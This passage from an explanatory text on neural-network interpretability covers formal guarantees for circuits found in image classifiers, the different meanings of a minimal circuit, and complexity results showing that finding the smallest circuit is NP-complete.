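| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 filters | 19.2 filters | 46.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 12.6 neurons | 15.8 neurons | 19.2% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 filters | 29.6 filters | 27.6% |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 filters | 6.8 filters | 9.5% |

The guarantee adds at most a few nodes to a circuit, so reliability and small size conflict little here. But finding one circuit with the guarantee took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, compared with less than half a second for the sampling method. Verifiers also remain limited on the largest current models.

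A second guarantee, which covers the choice of ablation, requires the circuit to work for every set of values that the removed nodes could take on an image in the region. This is the strictest form of the adversarial test. Depending on the image collection, only 38% to 58% of the circuits found with zero ablation met this requirement, as did 33% to 63% of those found by substituting averages. The circuits with a proof were about the same size as the others, and slightly smaller for handwritten digits.

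The stronger requirement also keeps a working circuit from breaking when a node is added. Without it, this can happen, as in the six-node example, where v₁ is sufficient but v₁ and v₂ together are not. If a circuit works whatever the other nodes do, putting one of them back only fixes that node at a value the proof already covered. Hadad and colleagues show that, under certain conditions on the regions, removing nodes one at a time under this requirement always ends in a circuit with no unnecessary part.

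The proofs concern only the circuit's outputs. A circuit with a guarantee cannot follow a different rule on nearby images, the way the pronoun circuits did on nearby sentences. But the guarantee does not cover images outside the region, and someone still has to name the circuit's nodes and test those names separately.

### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

A person who has to trace a graph would like the smallest one that works. "Smallest" can mean several things, which the six-node example helps to separate:

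| Circuit | In what sense it is minimal |
|---|---|
| v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ | removing at least one particular node (v₁, for instance) breaks it |
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | removing any single node breaks it, but removing v₂ and v₃ together does not |
| v₂, v₄ | removing any node or group of nodes breaks it |
| v₁ | no working circuit has fewer nodes |

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, showed that finding a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces an MLP's answer on just one input is NP-complete. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case. The problem remains hard for shallow networks. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can guarantee a circuit whose size is within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest possible.

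Requiring the circuit to work on every possible input makes the problem even harder. Two forward passes are enough to check a proposed circuit on one input, but checking it on all inputs can be infeasible, since 784 black or white pixels can form 2⁷⁸⁴ different images. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap in difficulty partly explains why circuits often pass tests on the available data and then fail on other inputs.

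The weakest kind of minimality in the table is easy to reach. A search can list the neurons in any order and look for a point where the first k neurons are enough but the first k − 1 are not. Halving the remaining range at each step takes about 10 tests for 1,000 neurons. The resulting circuit works and needs its last neuron, but its other neurons may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues think fast search methods often succeed because they find circuits of this kind. One such method, by Conmy and colleagues, goes through the components one at a time and removes each one if the output barely changes.

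These results describe the worst case, and trained networks could in principle have a structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues consider this unlikely on the evidence so far. The difficulty hardly matters in very small graphs because a computer can try every possibility, as Senthil Kumar did with 19 of his condensed circuits. A slightly oversized circuit also adds little work for someone tracing it, as long as they don't assume every node is necessary.

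Finding neurons to label is much easier than finding small circuits. Adolfi and colleagues show that a fast method can always find the neurons that are active on every example of a concept and inactive on every example without it. The method only requires running the network on the examples and reading the neurons' values, and it doesn't show whether the network uses those neurons for anything.
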